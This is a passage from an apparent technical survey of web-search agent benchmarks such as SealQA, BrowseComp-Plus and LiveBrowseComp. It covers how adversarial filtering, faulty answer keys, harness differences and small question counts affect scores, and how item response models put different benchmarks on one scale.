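| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 28.7% |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were one point apart on BrowseComp and 12 points apart on DeepWeb-Bench. The other two models beat DeepSeek by seven or eight points on BrowseComp's puzzles but did no better than it on DeepWeb-Bench's tables. Four models in different harnesses are not enough to establish a general rule, but there is no evidence in these results that a lead on one benchmark carries over to the other.

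Tongyi DeepResearch, a specialized search model, matched much larger general models at finding hidden answers, scoring around 80% on BrowseComp-Plus. But its reports had the lowest RACE score in the OPPO team's comparison.

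## Keeping only the questions that current models fail

Question writers can't be sure that models will find a question hard, whether it calls for a name, a list or a table. Most of the benchmarks described so far therefore used some form of adversarial filtering, which means running chosen models on the draft questions and keeping only those they answer wrongly. SimpleQA required a wrong answer from at least one of four models, BrowseComp required both ChatGPT and an early Deep Research to fail, and WideSearch dropped tasks that a model could complete from memory.

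Filtering is popular because it lowers scores immediately and running a model costs far less than a researcher's time. A new benchmark needs low scores at launch, since one that started at 90% would leave almost no room for improvement. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) tested an early version of filtering called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, removes the examples that most of them get right, and repeats. On one language-understanding dataset, accuracy typically fell by 15% to 35%.

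### How strict the rule is

A model's answers vary between attempts, so a filter can keep a question just because the model happened to get it wrong. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is wrong is 1 − p^k, and the chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of a correct answer | At least 1 of 4 attempts wrong | All 4 wrong | All 12 wrong |
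|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100% | 81% | 54% |
| 25% | 99.6% | 32% | 3% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.02% |
| 75% | 68% | 0.4% | Near 0 |
| 90% | 34% | 0.01% | Near 0 |

A rule like SimpleQA's, which keeps a question if a model gets it wrong at least once in four tries, will keep a question that the model usually gets right three times out of four 68% of the time. Suppose the draft questions range evenly from ones the model never answers correctly to ones it always does, so that it scores 50% overall. The model would still score about 42% when it tried the surviving questions again. This is consistent with GPT-4o's score of 38% on SimpleQA at launch, even though the writers had tried to make the questions hard for it.

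Stricter rules reduce this effect but don't remove it. In the same example, the model would score about 17% on another try at the questions it had failed four times, and 7% on those it had failed twelve times. A later score of 7% on a benchmark built with the twelve-failure rule would therefore not be evidence of progress.

A strict filter also makes a benchmark somewhat worse at separating the models available at launch, though it leaves room to measure later ones. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, most of them for agents. The three strongest models led the other five only slightly on the easiest and hardest tasks, and by the most on tasks of medium difficulty, which a strict filter removes.

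### SealQA: questions whose search results mislead

For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2025) applied a strict filter and deliberately wrote natural-looking questions that bring up conflicting or unhelpful pages in a search engine. One asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results highlight their 2018 Turing Award, but the reference answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Another asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Search results lead to 1729, which has two such sums but is not a cube. No cube is the sum of two positive cubes, so the correct response is to reject the question's premise.

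Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months, and each question took more than an hour on average. The team tested drafts on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without search. The main subset, SEAL-0, contains the 111 questions that all five models failed across 10 to 15 attempts. SEAL-HARD adds 143 difficult questions that did not meet this standard, for a total of 254.

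| Period | System | SEAL-0 score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | GPT-4.1 with search, one of the filter models | 0% |
| Launch | o4-mini, best setting | 6.3% |
| Launch | o3, best setting | 17.1% |
| After launch | GPT-5 | 43.2% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 42.3% |
| October 2026 | Glasseeker-9B | 50.0% |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.3% |
| November 2026 | Bathys 27B | 65.8% |

The October figures come from *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) and the November figures from *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Both teams trained their own small search agents. The best score has almost quadrupled since launch, and even Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary small model, now scores 28.8%, well above o3's score at launch.

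The order at the top is much less certain. Bathys 27B leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by five questions, and Bathys also checked its own answers and retried those that failed. The *Bathys* comparison has no SEAL-0 scores for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the true record may be higher. Scores also depend on the agent method used with the model. *Seer* (2026) reports that a model with 397 billion parameters rose from 31.5% to 40.5% when only that method changed.

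The reference answers also go out of date. Pham and colleagues classify about 69% of the SEAL-HARD questions as having answers that change over time, and promise regular updates. If LeCun, Hinton and Bengio win another prize together, a model that finds it will be marked wrong until someone corrects the reference answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) addresses this by instructing models to answer as of a stated year.

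### How much of the difficulty has a known cause

A filter shows that certain models failed a question, but not why. If the builders know the cause, a higher score shows that models have become better at handling it. SealQA is meant to be hard because the search results for its questions are misleading, and some of its tests check whether that is why models fail.

DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of SEAL-HARD questions correctly from memory, but only 11.0% when the researchers added Google results to its prompt. On questions whose answers never change, its accuracy fell by almost 18 percentage points.

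But misleading search results account for only part of the failures. The team also gave models only a page that supported the right answer, which removes the search problem. GPT-4.1 rose from 20.5% to 48.0%, so bad search results explain roughly a third of the questions it had missed, and it failed the rest even with the right page. Many of these questions require counting, reading tables or combining facts, which is hard in any document. Some reference answers may also be wrong. Five researchers who had not written the questions tried 50 of them, with 15 minutes for each, and matched the reference answer 39% of the time on average. When given five pages, one of which contained the answer, they matched it only 50% of the time.

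GPT-5 scored 43% on SEAL-0, and its overall SEAL-HARD score implies about 80% on the other 143 questions in SEAL-HARD. The same team wrote both sets around the same kind of trap, so the gap is a rough measure of what the filter added. GPT-5 was not one of the filter models, so the filter found questions that stayed hard for a later model. These questions could be harder because they require more skill or because more of them are defective, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

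Search companies have begun to advertise SealQA scores as they did SimpleQA scores. In *Tavily Ranks #1 on SealQA and SimpleQA*, Hadar reports that Tavily's search service scored 97.6% on SimpleQA and 49.5% on SEAL-0, using a single search and a small OpenAI model to read the results. A vendor's claim to be first deserves little weight. The 48-point gap between the two benchmarks is more useful, because both scores come from the same simple setup and the gap is too large to be explained by how the company presented its results.

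### Why faulty questions survive

A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes a filter that keeps only what models fail, because any model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. As models improve, the filter removes more of the sound questions, leaving a higher proportion of faulty ones.

Suppose a share e of the drafts have faulty answers, the filter model answers a share a of the sound drafts correctly, and it never matches a faulty answer. Among the questions it fails, the share that are faulty is

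e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts, of which 30 are faulty.

| Accuracy on sound drafts | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 98% | 19 | 30 | 61% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

When a model scores 98%, most of the questions it fails are faulty. To end up with 500 sound questions, the builders would need to write about 26,000 drafts and find roughly 770 faulty questions mixed in with the sound ones.

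To bring the share of faulty questions back down to the original 3%, human checkers must catch faulty questions at the same rate as the model correctly answers sound ones. They can miss half of the faulty questions if the model answers 50% of the sound ones, but only one in fifty if it answers 98%. Using several models or many attempts has the same effect as using a stronger model, because each extra attempt can eliminate more sound questions.

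The formula somewhat overstates the share of kept questions with wrong answer keys, because a model can give the same wrong answer that appears in the key. If the model matched half of these wrong answers, the share at 98% accuracy would fall from 61% to 44%.

Audits have found, as expected, that reference answers are defective more often on questions that models fail. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examined 508 questions that models answer by writing a database query. Experts judged the reference query defective in 7.5% of sampled questions where the grader had accepted every model's answer. The paper's figures imply a rate of about a third where the grader had rejected at least one answer. In one case, the reference query searched for a student named "timmothy ward" in lower case and returned nothing, because the database stored the name with capitals. A model that found the student's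 phone number was therefore marked wrong.

Filtering keeps vague questions for the same reason it keeps faulty ones. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to four language-understanding datasets and found that it selected too many examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Comparisons between models then depended on the most disputed labels.

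Shi and colleagues show how much checking a filtered benchmark can need. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, and human reviewers then cut them to just over 110. A senior panel chose 100 of those, and 82 remained after others repaired or dropped the broken ones. The reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. For example, four tasks from Gaia2 depended on simulated events that the converted version never triggered, so no agent could have passed them.

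The best agent in the paper, which uses GPT-5.5, solved only 28.0% of the remaining tasks. But with 82 tasks, the margin of error on that score is about ten points in either direction, so the benchmark cannot separate systems of similar ability.

Pang and colleagues try to catch defects earlier, in a pipeline that writes practice questions for their agents. One program searches for a second answer that fits all the clues, and a strong model must find the intended answer with clear sources before the pipeline accepts a question. Another agent then tries the question. The pipeline sends it back to be made harder if that agent succeeds quickly, or on to further review if the agent fails. These checks guard against impossible questions, but a benchmark built this way would contain only questions that the strong model can solve, so that model's scores would start near the maximum.

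### Filtering by human effort

Builders can instead discard the questions that people answer too easily. BrowseComp used a ten-minute limit, and LiveBrowseComp gave three people 30 minutes each. Faulty questions also survive this filter, but they make up a smaller share of what remains because people eliminate fewer sound questions than a strong model does. If each of three people independently had a 30% chance of solving any sound question, about a third of the sound questions would survive. If 3% of the drafts were faulty, faulty questions would then make up about 8% of the final set, compared with 61% after filtering with a model that solves 98% of sound questions.

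People also don't get better at searching with every model release, so the same time limit sets a similar standard each year. Since no model takes part, the filter cannot put any particular developer's models at a disadvantage. But as BLUR showed, human time is a poor guide to difficulty for agents, which is one reason many builders use both kinds of filter.

Benchmark builders have to check people's answers against the answer key as well as record how long they take, because a quick answer can be wrong. The researchers who tried SealQA's questions answered within five minutes in 53% of cases, but only about half of those answers were correct.

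### Bias against the filter models

The models used as filters start at a disadvantage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why for panels that keep a question only if fewer than half of their models solve it. One model's result changes the outcome only when the others are at the threshold, and then the question is kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. A model's effect on the selection therefore can't raise its score on the final set, as long as the answers used for filtering are also the ones scored.

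The penalty depends mainly on how many models are on the panel. Li simulated many panels using stored results from the coding benchmark BigCodeBench. A model on a panel of eight scored 4.1 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. On a panel of 96, the difference was 0.4 points. When Li scored the models' answers to a different version of the same prompts, the penalty on a panel of eight fell to 1.2 points, which suggests that most of it comes from the particular answers used to choose the questions.

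Related models also lose points, though fewer. When four of the eight panel members came from one model family, models in that family that had not voted lost about 0.7 points compared with similar models from other families. Phang and colleagues had earlier found a much larger effect when they filtered with a single model, with models built on the same base scoring far below others. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but their strongest filters reduced every model's score to 45% or less, not far above guessing, and the ranking became unstable.

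These effects don't always change the ranking of capable models. Li examined the questions that MMLU-Pro, a popular exam benchmark, kept from its predecessor after filtering with eight models and a later review. Many pairs of models changed order, but these were mostly weak models that scored close to chance. Among 35 models that did clearly better than chance, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for randomly chosen questions.

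SimpleQA used four OpenAI models to filter its questions, so Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude's scores were also low, and they concluded that the difficulty was general. This result rules out the worst case, in which the questions were easy for every other developer's models, but the filtering could still have lowered GPT-4o's score by several points. Ruling that out would require both companies' scores on the draft questions that the writers discarded.

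On SEAL-0, the penalty reduces GPT-4.1's score to 0%, the same as the tiny Llama 3.2 3B's, although GPT-4.1 leads by 20.5% to 3.5% on SEAL-HARD with search. SEAL-HARD is therefore better for comparing later models with GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1's score there is probably still a little too low.

### An attempt that failed to make tasks harder

Filtering for questions that models fail eventually finds no more sound ones. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes a benchmark that the firm built but decided not to use for ranking models. It has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Agents see only screenshots and act by clicking and typing, and a program checks the saved files item by item. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

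The firm tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of these methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

Most of the points the leaders lost came from two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100%, Astra 99.9% and Terra 99.6%, so the order of the leaders depended on those two. A builder could easily add 50 more line-following tasks and get much lower scores, but the benchmark would then measure line tracing rather than office work.

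The same thing can happen with web questions. When the best models fail a question in GAIA or BrowseComp, the cause may be a PDF that won't open, a misread chart or a wrong reference answer. Keeping only those questions would lower the scores without testing search any better. If GPT-6 Astra can answer 91.5% of sound BrowseComp-style questions, as its score suggests, and 3% of newly drafted questions are faulty, about 27% of the questions it fails will be faulty.

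It is easier, however, to make web questions harder while keeping them fair. An office task has to state what the user wants and supply the files, so its builder can hide little without making the instructions unclear. A web question is meant to hide its answer. The builder can use clues that fit more candidates, require a longer list, or choose a fact that popular pages get wrong, and a checker with the answer can still confirm it. SealQA's questions are much shorter than most of BrowseComp's, yet they remained difficult for search agents in November 2026. The office tasks also come from one firm, which gives few details of its failed attempts to make them harder, so another team might still find a fair way to do it.

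## Measuring how much room a benchmark has left

Judging whether a benchmark can still measure progress requires the best current score, the ceiling (the highest score a perfect system could get), and the closed-book score (what a model gets without searching). The usable range is the gap between the closed-book score and the ceiling, where better searching can raise the score. Even with a wide usable range, a benchmark with few questions cannot detect small differences between models.

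### The two ends of the range

Estimating a benchmark's ceiling requires rechecking its reference answers. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. Its program splits a question into separate requirements, looks for documents that support them, and marks each requirement as supported, not found or contradicted. It flagged questions where the reference answer failed a requirement or where several answers met all of them. People then reviewed the flagged questions and confirmed 10 errors. One question described an article's author as the recipient of an architecture medal that had gone to someone else with the same name. Another asked for an esports player's previous team and accepted only one of three correct answers.

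Ten errors in 200 questions suggest a ceiling of about 95%, with a margin of roughly three points either way. Narrowing the margin to one point for the full BrowseComp would require rechecking about 750 of its 1,266 questions. The true ceiling could be lower, because nobody reviewed the questions that the program did not flag. It could also be higher, because a perfect system can still get some faulty questions right. The mistake about the medal, for example, does not stop a solver from finding the film the question asks for.

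Chen and colleagues, who built BrowseComp-Plus, tested the ceiling differently, by giving GPT-4.1 all the documents that supported each answer so that it did not have to search. It scored 93.5%, and a perfect system should do at least as well. People reviewed the remaining 6.5% and concluded that the documents did support the answers and the model had reasoned badly. The ceiling for BrowseComp-Plus is therefore probably between 93% and 98%. The ceiling for the original BrowseComp may be slightly lower, since it includes questions that Chen and colleagues dropped because they could not verify the evidence.

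The lower end of the range is the model's score without tools, which varies by model. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 26.2% without tools and GPT-4.1 scored 3.9%. With a ceiling of 95%, the usable range is about 69 points for GPT-5 and 91 for GPT-4.1. With the same search tool, they scored 70.1% and 35.4%, so GPT-5 had covered 64% of its range and GPT-4.1 35%. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3, the only models to score much above the rest without tools, may have been trained on BrowseComp's questions.

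The closed-book score and the score with search are comparable only if they use the same scoring. Subtracting a pass@4 closed-book score from a single-attempt ceiling would make the range look too narrow. On SimpleQA Verified, the range has nearly disappeared for the best model, which answers 94% of the questions from memory.

### Why human scores are a poor ceiling

Human scores are not a reliable ceiling for AI scores on a benchmark. On GAIA, people scored 92% and the best reported AI score is 93.4%. On BrowseComp, people scored about 30% and the best reported AI score is 91.5%, more than 60 points higher.

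The two human scores differ so much because they depend on how much patience the questions require. People took less than 20 minutes on average to answer GAIA's questions, but they could not answer most of BrowseComp's even after searching for at least two hours. Their failures do not mean that the answers are wrong or impossible to find. An agent that can open hundreds of pages without getting tired can find answers after a person would have given up.

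A human score is still useful for comparing a system with a person who has a set amount of time, and a high score is evidence that most questions are sound. But a low score could mean either that the benchmark is full of errors or that it requires many tedious searches.

### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

If two systems both score close to s on n questions, the smallest gap in their totals that is reliable at the usual 95% level is about

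1.96 × √( 2s(1 − s) / n ).

For scores near 92% on the 165 public GAIA questions, the formula gives about 6 points. The table applies it to other benchmarks, for systems near the top and in the middle of the scale.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest reliable gap near 92% | Smallest reliable gap near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, public set | 165 | 5.9 points | 10.8 points |
| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
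| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 2.6 points | 4.8 points |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 2.1 points | 3.9 points |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |

Solving the formula for the number of questions shows that a 2-point gap near 92% meets the threshold when a benchmark has about 1,400 questions. Even then, if one system really is 2 points better, the observed gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Detecting the difference four times out of five takes about 2,900 questions.

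A benchmark can show a clear improvement only if its headroom is larger than the smallest reliable gap between two scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, about 3.5 points below a ceiling of 95%. A lead there must exceed about 2 points to be reliable, so the benchmark has room for one more clear improvement. On GAIA's public set, the ceiling is about 84% if no system can match the 27 reference answers that anivenu's audit found defective. The best agent in the Princeton comparison scored 79.2%, and a gap near that score must be almost 9 points to be reliable, so even a perfect system's total score would not be reliably higher than that agent's.

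### Room without separation

Models score below 2% on *LiveBrowseComp* without tools, and the best one, GPT-5.4, scores 43.2% with them, so more than half of the usable range is still unused. But the top five models are within 4.9 points of each other, with DeepSeek V4 Pro the lowest of them at 38.3%.

The first- and fifth-ranked models are 4.9 points apart. With 335 questions and a single run per model, the gap would have to be about 7.4 points to be reliable. Five equally good models would typically show a slightly larger gap by chance. The benchmark has therefore stagnated even though every score is below 50%. Its value on the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, 0.91, would also indicate that the top scores are very tightly packed.

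The benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones, with GPT-5.4 leading the last-placed MiniMax M2.5 by 15 points, but its difficulty did not help it separate the leaders. On BrowseComp, first and fifth place among the same eleven models were 10.3 points apart, three times the gap needed to separate them reliably. *LiveBrowseComp* also notes that the gaps between models shrank, and suggests that BrowseComp had exaggerated them by rewarding broad knowledge. If so, some of the lost separation did not reflect search skill. The small number of questions also matters, since a 4.9-point gap would have been reliable with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

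The 7.4-point threshold is somewhat too strict, because each score is already an average over four attempts. How much the averaging lowers the threshold depends on how much a model's results on the same question vary between attempts. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a given question, the threshold stays at 7.4 points. If it has the same chance of success on every question, four attempts halve the threshold to 3.7 points. Real models are somewhere in between, so the published averages are not enough to tell whether GPT-5.4 is better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

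Comparing the two models question by question could show whether the 4.9-point lead is reliable. In a single run, that lead is about 16 of the 335 questions. By the rule used earlier for paired comparisons, it is reliable if the models disagree on no more than about 70 questions. They would disagree on about 162 if their successes were unrelated, but strong models often fail on the same questions, so the number could be below 70. A paired comparison is unlikely to separate first place from second, because GPT-5.4 leads Seed 2.0 by only about 6 questions, which would be reliable only if those models disagreed on 8 or fewer.

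The remaining option is to write more questions. If each model is run once and only total scores are compared, a benchmark would need about 770 questions to confirm a 4.9-point gap between the first- and fifth-place models, and about 6,500 to confirm the 1.7-point gap between first and second. Each LiveBrowseComp question requires at least eight people, so running the models more often and publishing the result for every question would take far less work.

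### BrowseComp-Plus: holding the documents fixed

Even a large and reliable gap between scores may not come from the models, because the harness, including its search tool, also affects the score. To measure how much the search tool contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the documents the same. They can't do this on the live web, where pages change and search companies keep their methods secret.

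Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to solve this problem. They started with BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer. The model then listed the clues in the question and a web page that supported each clue. It failed to do this for 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because they could not download at least one of the pages.

Fourteen university students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They had to highlight the passage that supported each clue and decide whether the documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. The checking took more than 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.

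To make the search difficult, the team also used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query. Most of these pages are about the right subjects but do not contain the answer. The final collection has 100,195 documents, including an average of six per question that contain supporting evidence.

A search tool returns the five best matches from this collection, and the model reads the beginning of each. The following scores use two search tools. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then finds documents with numbers similar to the query's.

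| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% |

The better search tool alone raised GPT-5's score by 14 points, about a third of its total gain from searching. The weaker models gained proportionally more, and Claude Sonnet 4's score more than doubled.

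The choice of tool also changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but loses by 8.1 points with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With 830 questions, both gaps are too large to be due to chance. A leaderboard that used only one of the tools would still rank these two models in the wrong order for anyone who used the other.

Other parts of the harness also affect scores. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents instead of reading only their beginnings, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

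A fixed collection has drawbacks. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google on the live web, 10 points lower than with the better tool on the fixed collection, so the scores do not carry over to the open web. The collection is also far smaller than the web, and it includes the evidence for every question. Because o3 proposed most of that evidence, the benchmark may favor the kind of pages o3 tends to find. The collection contains only text, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can use an interactive page or read a scanned PDF.

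### Developers' scores and independent tests

Differences between harnesses are largest when developers test their own models. According to *BrowseComp*, a list of published scores kept by the company Steel, Google reported 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could search, browse and run code. The same model scored 67.0% in the harness used by *LiveBrowseComp*, which offered the same kinds of tools but with the limits on steps and context described earlier. The 19-point difference is larger than the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models in that paper's BrowseComp results.

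OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* shows how much scores depend on the amount of searching. As in its DeepSearchQA tests, the company kept the model and search engine the same and varied the number of search turns. These scores come from tests using Perplexity's search engine. The last row gives the scores from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

| Search turns allowed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
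| 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Best result at any effort, in OpenAI's table | 90.8% | 90.4% |

With one turn, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by more than 10 points. With 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 leads by almost 7 points. In OpenAI's table, the two are practically tied. These results can all be correct because they measure different things, such as how well a model uses a single search and how well it does when the budget hardly matters.

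At 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but also cost more per question, at $0.99 compared with $0.50. The choice of search engine changed scores by up to 7 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter's runs also have weaknesses. The models could again read only excerpts, and the number of questions varied from about 100 to more than 1,200, so small differences between configurations mean little.

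More computation can also make a small model look better than a large one. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini attempt each of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions several times, and used their program to pick the answer whose requirements had the most support. Its score rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with four, 67.5% with twelve and 70.0% with sixteen. With twelve attempts, it scored higher than the full GPT-5 in the same setup. Choosing the most common of four answers did not raise the score, because the correct answer often appeared only once among different wrong ones.

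Developers have good reason to publish their best result, since customers can use the same harness. But to find out which model is better, researchers need to run the models with the same tools and either the same budget or several budgets.

### Freezing the web

BrowseComp-Plus preserves a small set of documents for a known list of questions. A frozen web archive applies the same idea to more open-ended research. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes one such archive, called RetroSearch. The benchmark has 89 tasks of eight types, such as finding the original source of a claim or compiling a dataset. About 40% of the tasks come from research that the team's company, FutureSearch, did for clients. The similarly named DeepResearch Bench is a separate benchmark that grades whole reports.

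For each task, Bosse and colleagues downloaded and stored web pages that an agent can search and read as if it were online. The typical number of pages ranges from about 10,000 for tasks that ask an agent to judge a claim to about 111,000 for tasks that ask it to gather evidence. A model released two years later can search the same pages as earlier models, with no sources missing and no new pages that give away the answer. They report that agents performed about as well with the archive as on the live web.

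An archive contains only pages that someone thought to save. If a future agent searches in an unexpected way, it may look for a useful page that exists on the web but not in the archive, and its score will be too low. Later models will also have trained on more of the archived pages, which raises the score they can get without searching and narrows the benchmark's usable range. Bosse and colleagues run every task without tools as a control, which would reveal this change if they repeated it for each new model.

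### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark runs out of room, researchers move to a harder one and can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. A score of 40% on LiveBrowseComp could reflect more skill than 60% on BrowseComp. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests, can help compare such scores. They estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

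The simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Messier* (2026) applies to AI agents. The probability that a model with ability θ completes a task with difficulty β is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below.

More detailed versions add other properties of a question. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, and sets a minimum probability for lucky guesses. That minimum is one in four for a multiple-choice question with four options, and zero for questions that require a written answer, such as those in BrowseComp. Statistical models of this kind can also help find faulty questions by revealing those that weak systems get right and strong ones get wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks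 with Item Response Theory* found that some of the questions it flagged had no stable best answer, for example because the right answer depended on a convention.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

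score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that shows how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 80% on benchmark A and 40% on benchmark B, and the benchmarks have the same slope. A second model, tested only on B, scores 60%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the first model has odds of 4 on A and 2/3 on B. The second model has odds of 1.5 on B, which are 2.25 times as high as the first model's. The formula implies that its odds on A would also be 2.25 times as high, or 9, which means a score of 90%. The index applies the same reasoning to all its models and benchmarks at once,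 using the values that fit best.

The slope, α, determines how long a benchmark remains useful. A model must gain about 2.77/α points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI gives the examples of WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. Models need to gain about 35 points for this increase on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well but quickly becomes too easy.

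*A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting dilemma for benchmark builders. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and useless for others. If the difficulty varies widely, the test works for more models but has fewer questions near the level of any one of them, so its results are noisier. Adding questions improves sensitivity at every level.

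The formula shows that a benchmark is worse at detecting differences in capability near 92% than near 50%, even though the smallest reliable gap in the earlier table was smaller near 92%. To raise its score by one point, a model near 92% has to gain about 3.4 times as much capability as a model near 50%. This outweighs the smaller gap, so the smallest detectable difference in capability is about 1.8 times as large near 92% as near 50%. A benchmark with 1,000 questions therefore measures capability about as precisely near 92% as one with 300 questions would near 50%.

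### What the index assumes

The index's main assumption is that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that this assumption is false but chose it for simplicity. They fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its predictions were fairly accurate for benchmarks with many scores, though it underestimated some Claude models on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several on a geography benchmark with images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each model four separate abilities.

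A single score on a web search benchmark cannot show that models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 lose different numbers of points when the questions change to recent facts. A model that knows a lot but searches badly can get the same score as one that knows less but searches well.

The formula also assumes that scores can reach 100%, but label errors keep the ceiling of real benchmarks lower. Suppose a model scores 92% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. If the true ceiling is 95%, the model's capability is about 10 index points higher than the formula gives. Ho and colleagues mention that errors can make scores level off early. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the scores, but only if they have a good estimate of the ceiling. Including other benchmarks where the model's score is not near the ceiling also reduces the error in its overall capability estimate.

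When almost every model fails a new benchmark, the scores give little information about how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If a model meets this rule, its scores outside this range can still count.

Finally, the index depends on the quality of the scores that go into it. Developers report many of these scores using different harnesses, and Epoch AI warns that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's own tests reduce these problems but do not remove them. The index's values also have no direct practical meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with time-horizon measures, which express ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete and are easier to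 interpret but cover fewer benchmarks.

### When to refresh, extend or retire a benchmark

The right remedy depends on what the measurements above show. If the closed-book score is rising while scores with search still have room, models are learning the answers, and the builder should replace the old questions with new ones of the same kind. If the leading scores are close together but far below the ceiling, as on LiveBrowseComp, the test needs more questions or more runs. Harder questions would probably make this worse, since the leaders already fail more than half of the current ones. If the headroom is smaller than the smallest reliable gap, the benchmark can no longer show that a new leader is better, and developers should stop using it to rank the best systems.

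Builders should also repair faulty questions. *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tasks with a shared document collection, sends questions with false premises, ambiguous wording or outdated answers for repair instead of assuming the reference answer is correct. Its reviewers are not allowed to treat a failed search as proof that an answer is wrong. Repairs can raise the highest achievable score by a few points, but they also change the test, so scores from before and after a repair are not strictly comparable.

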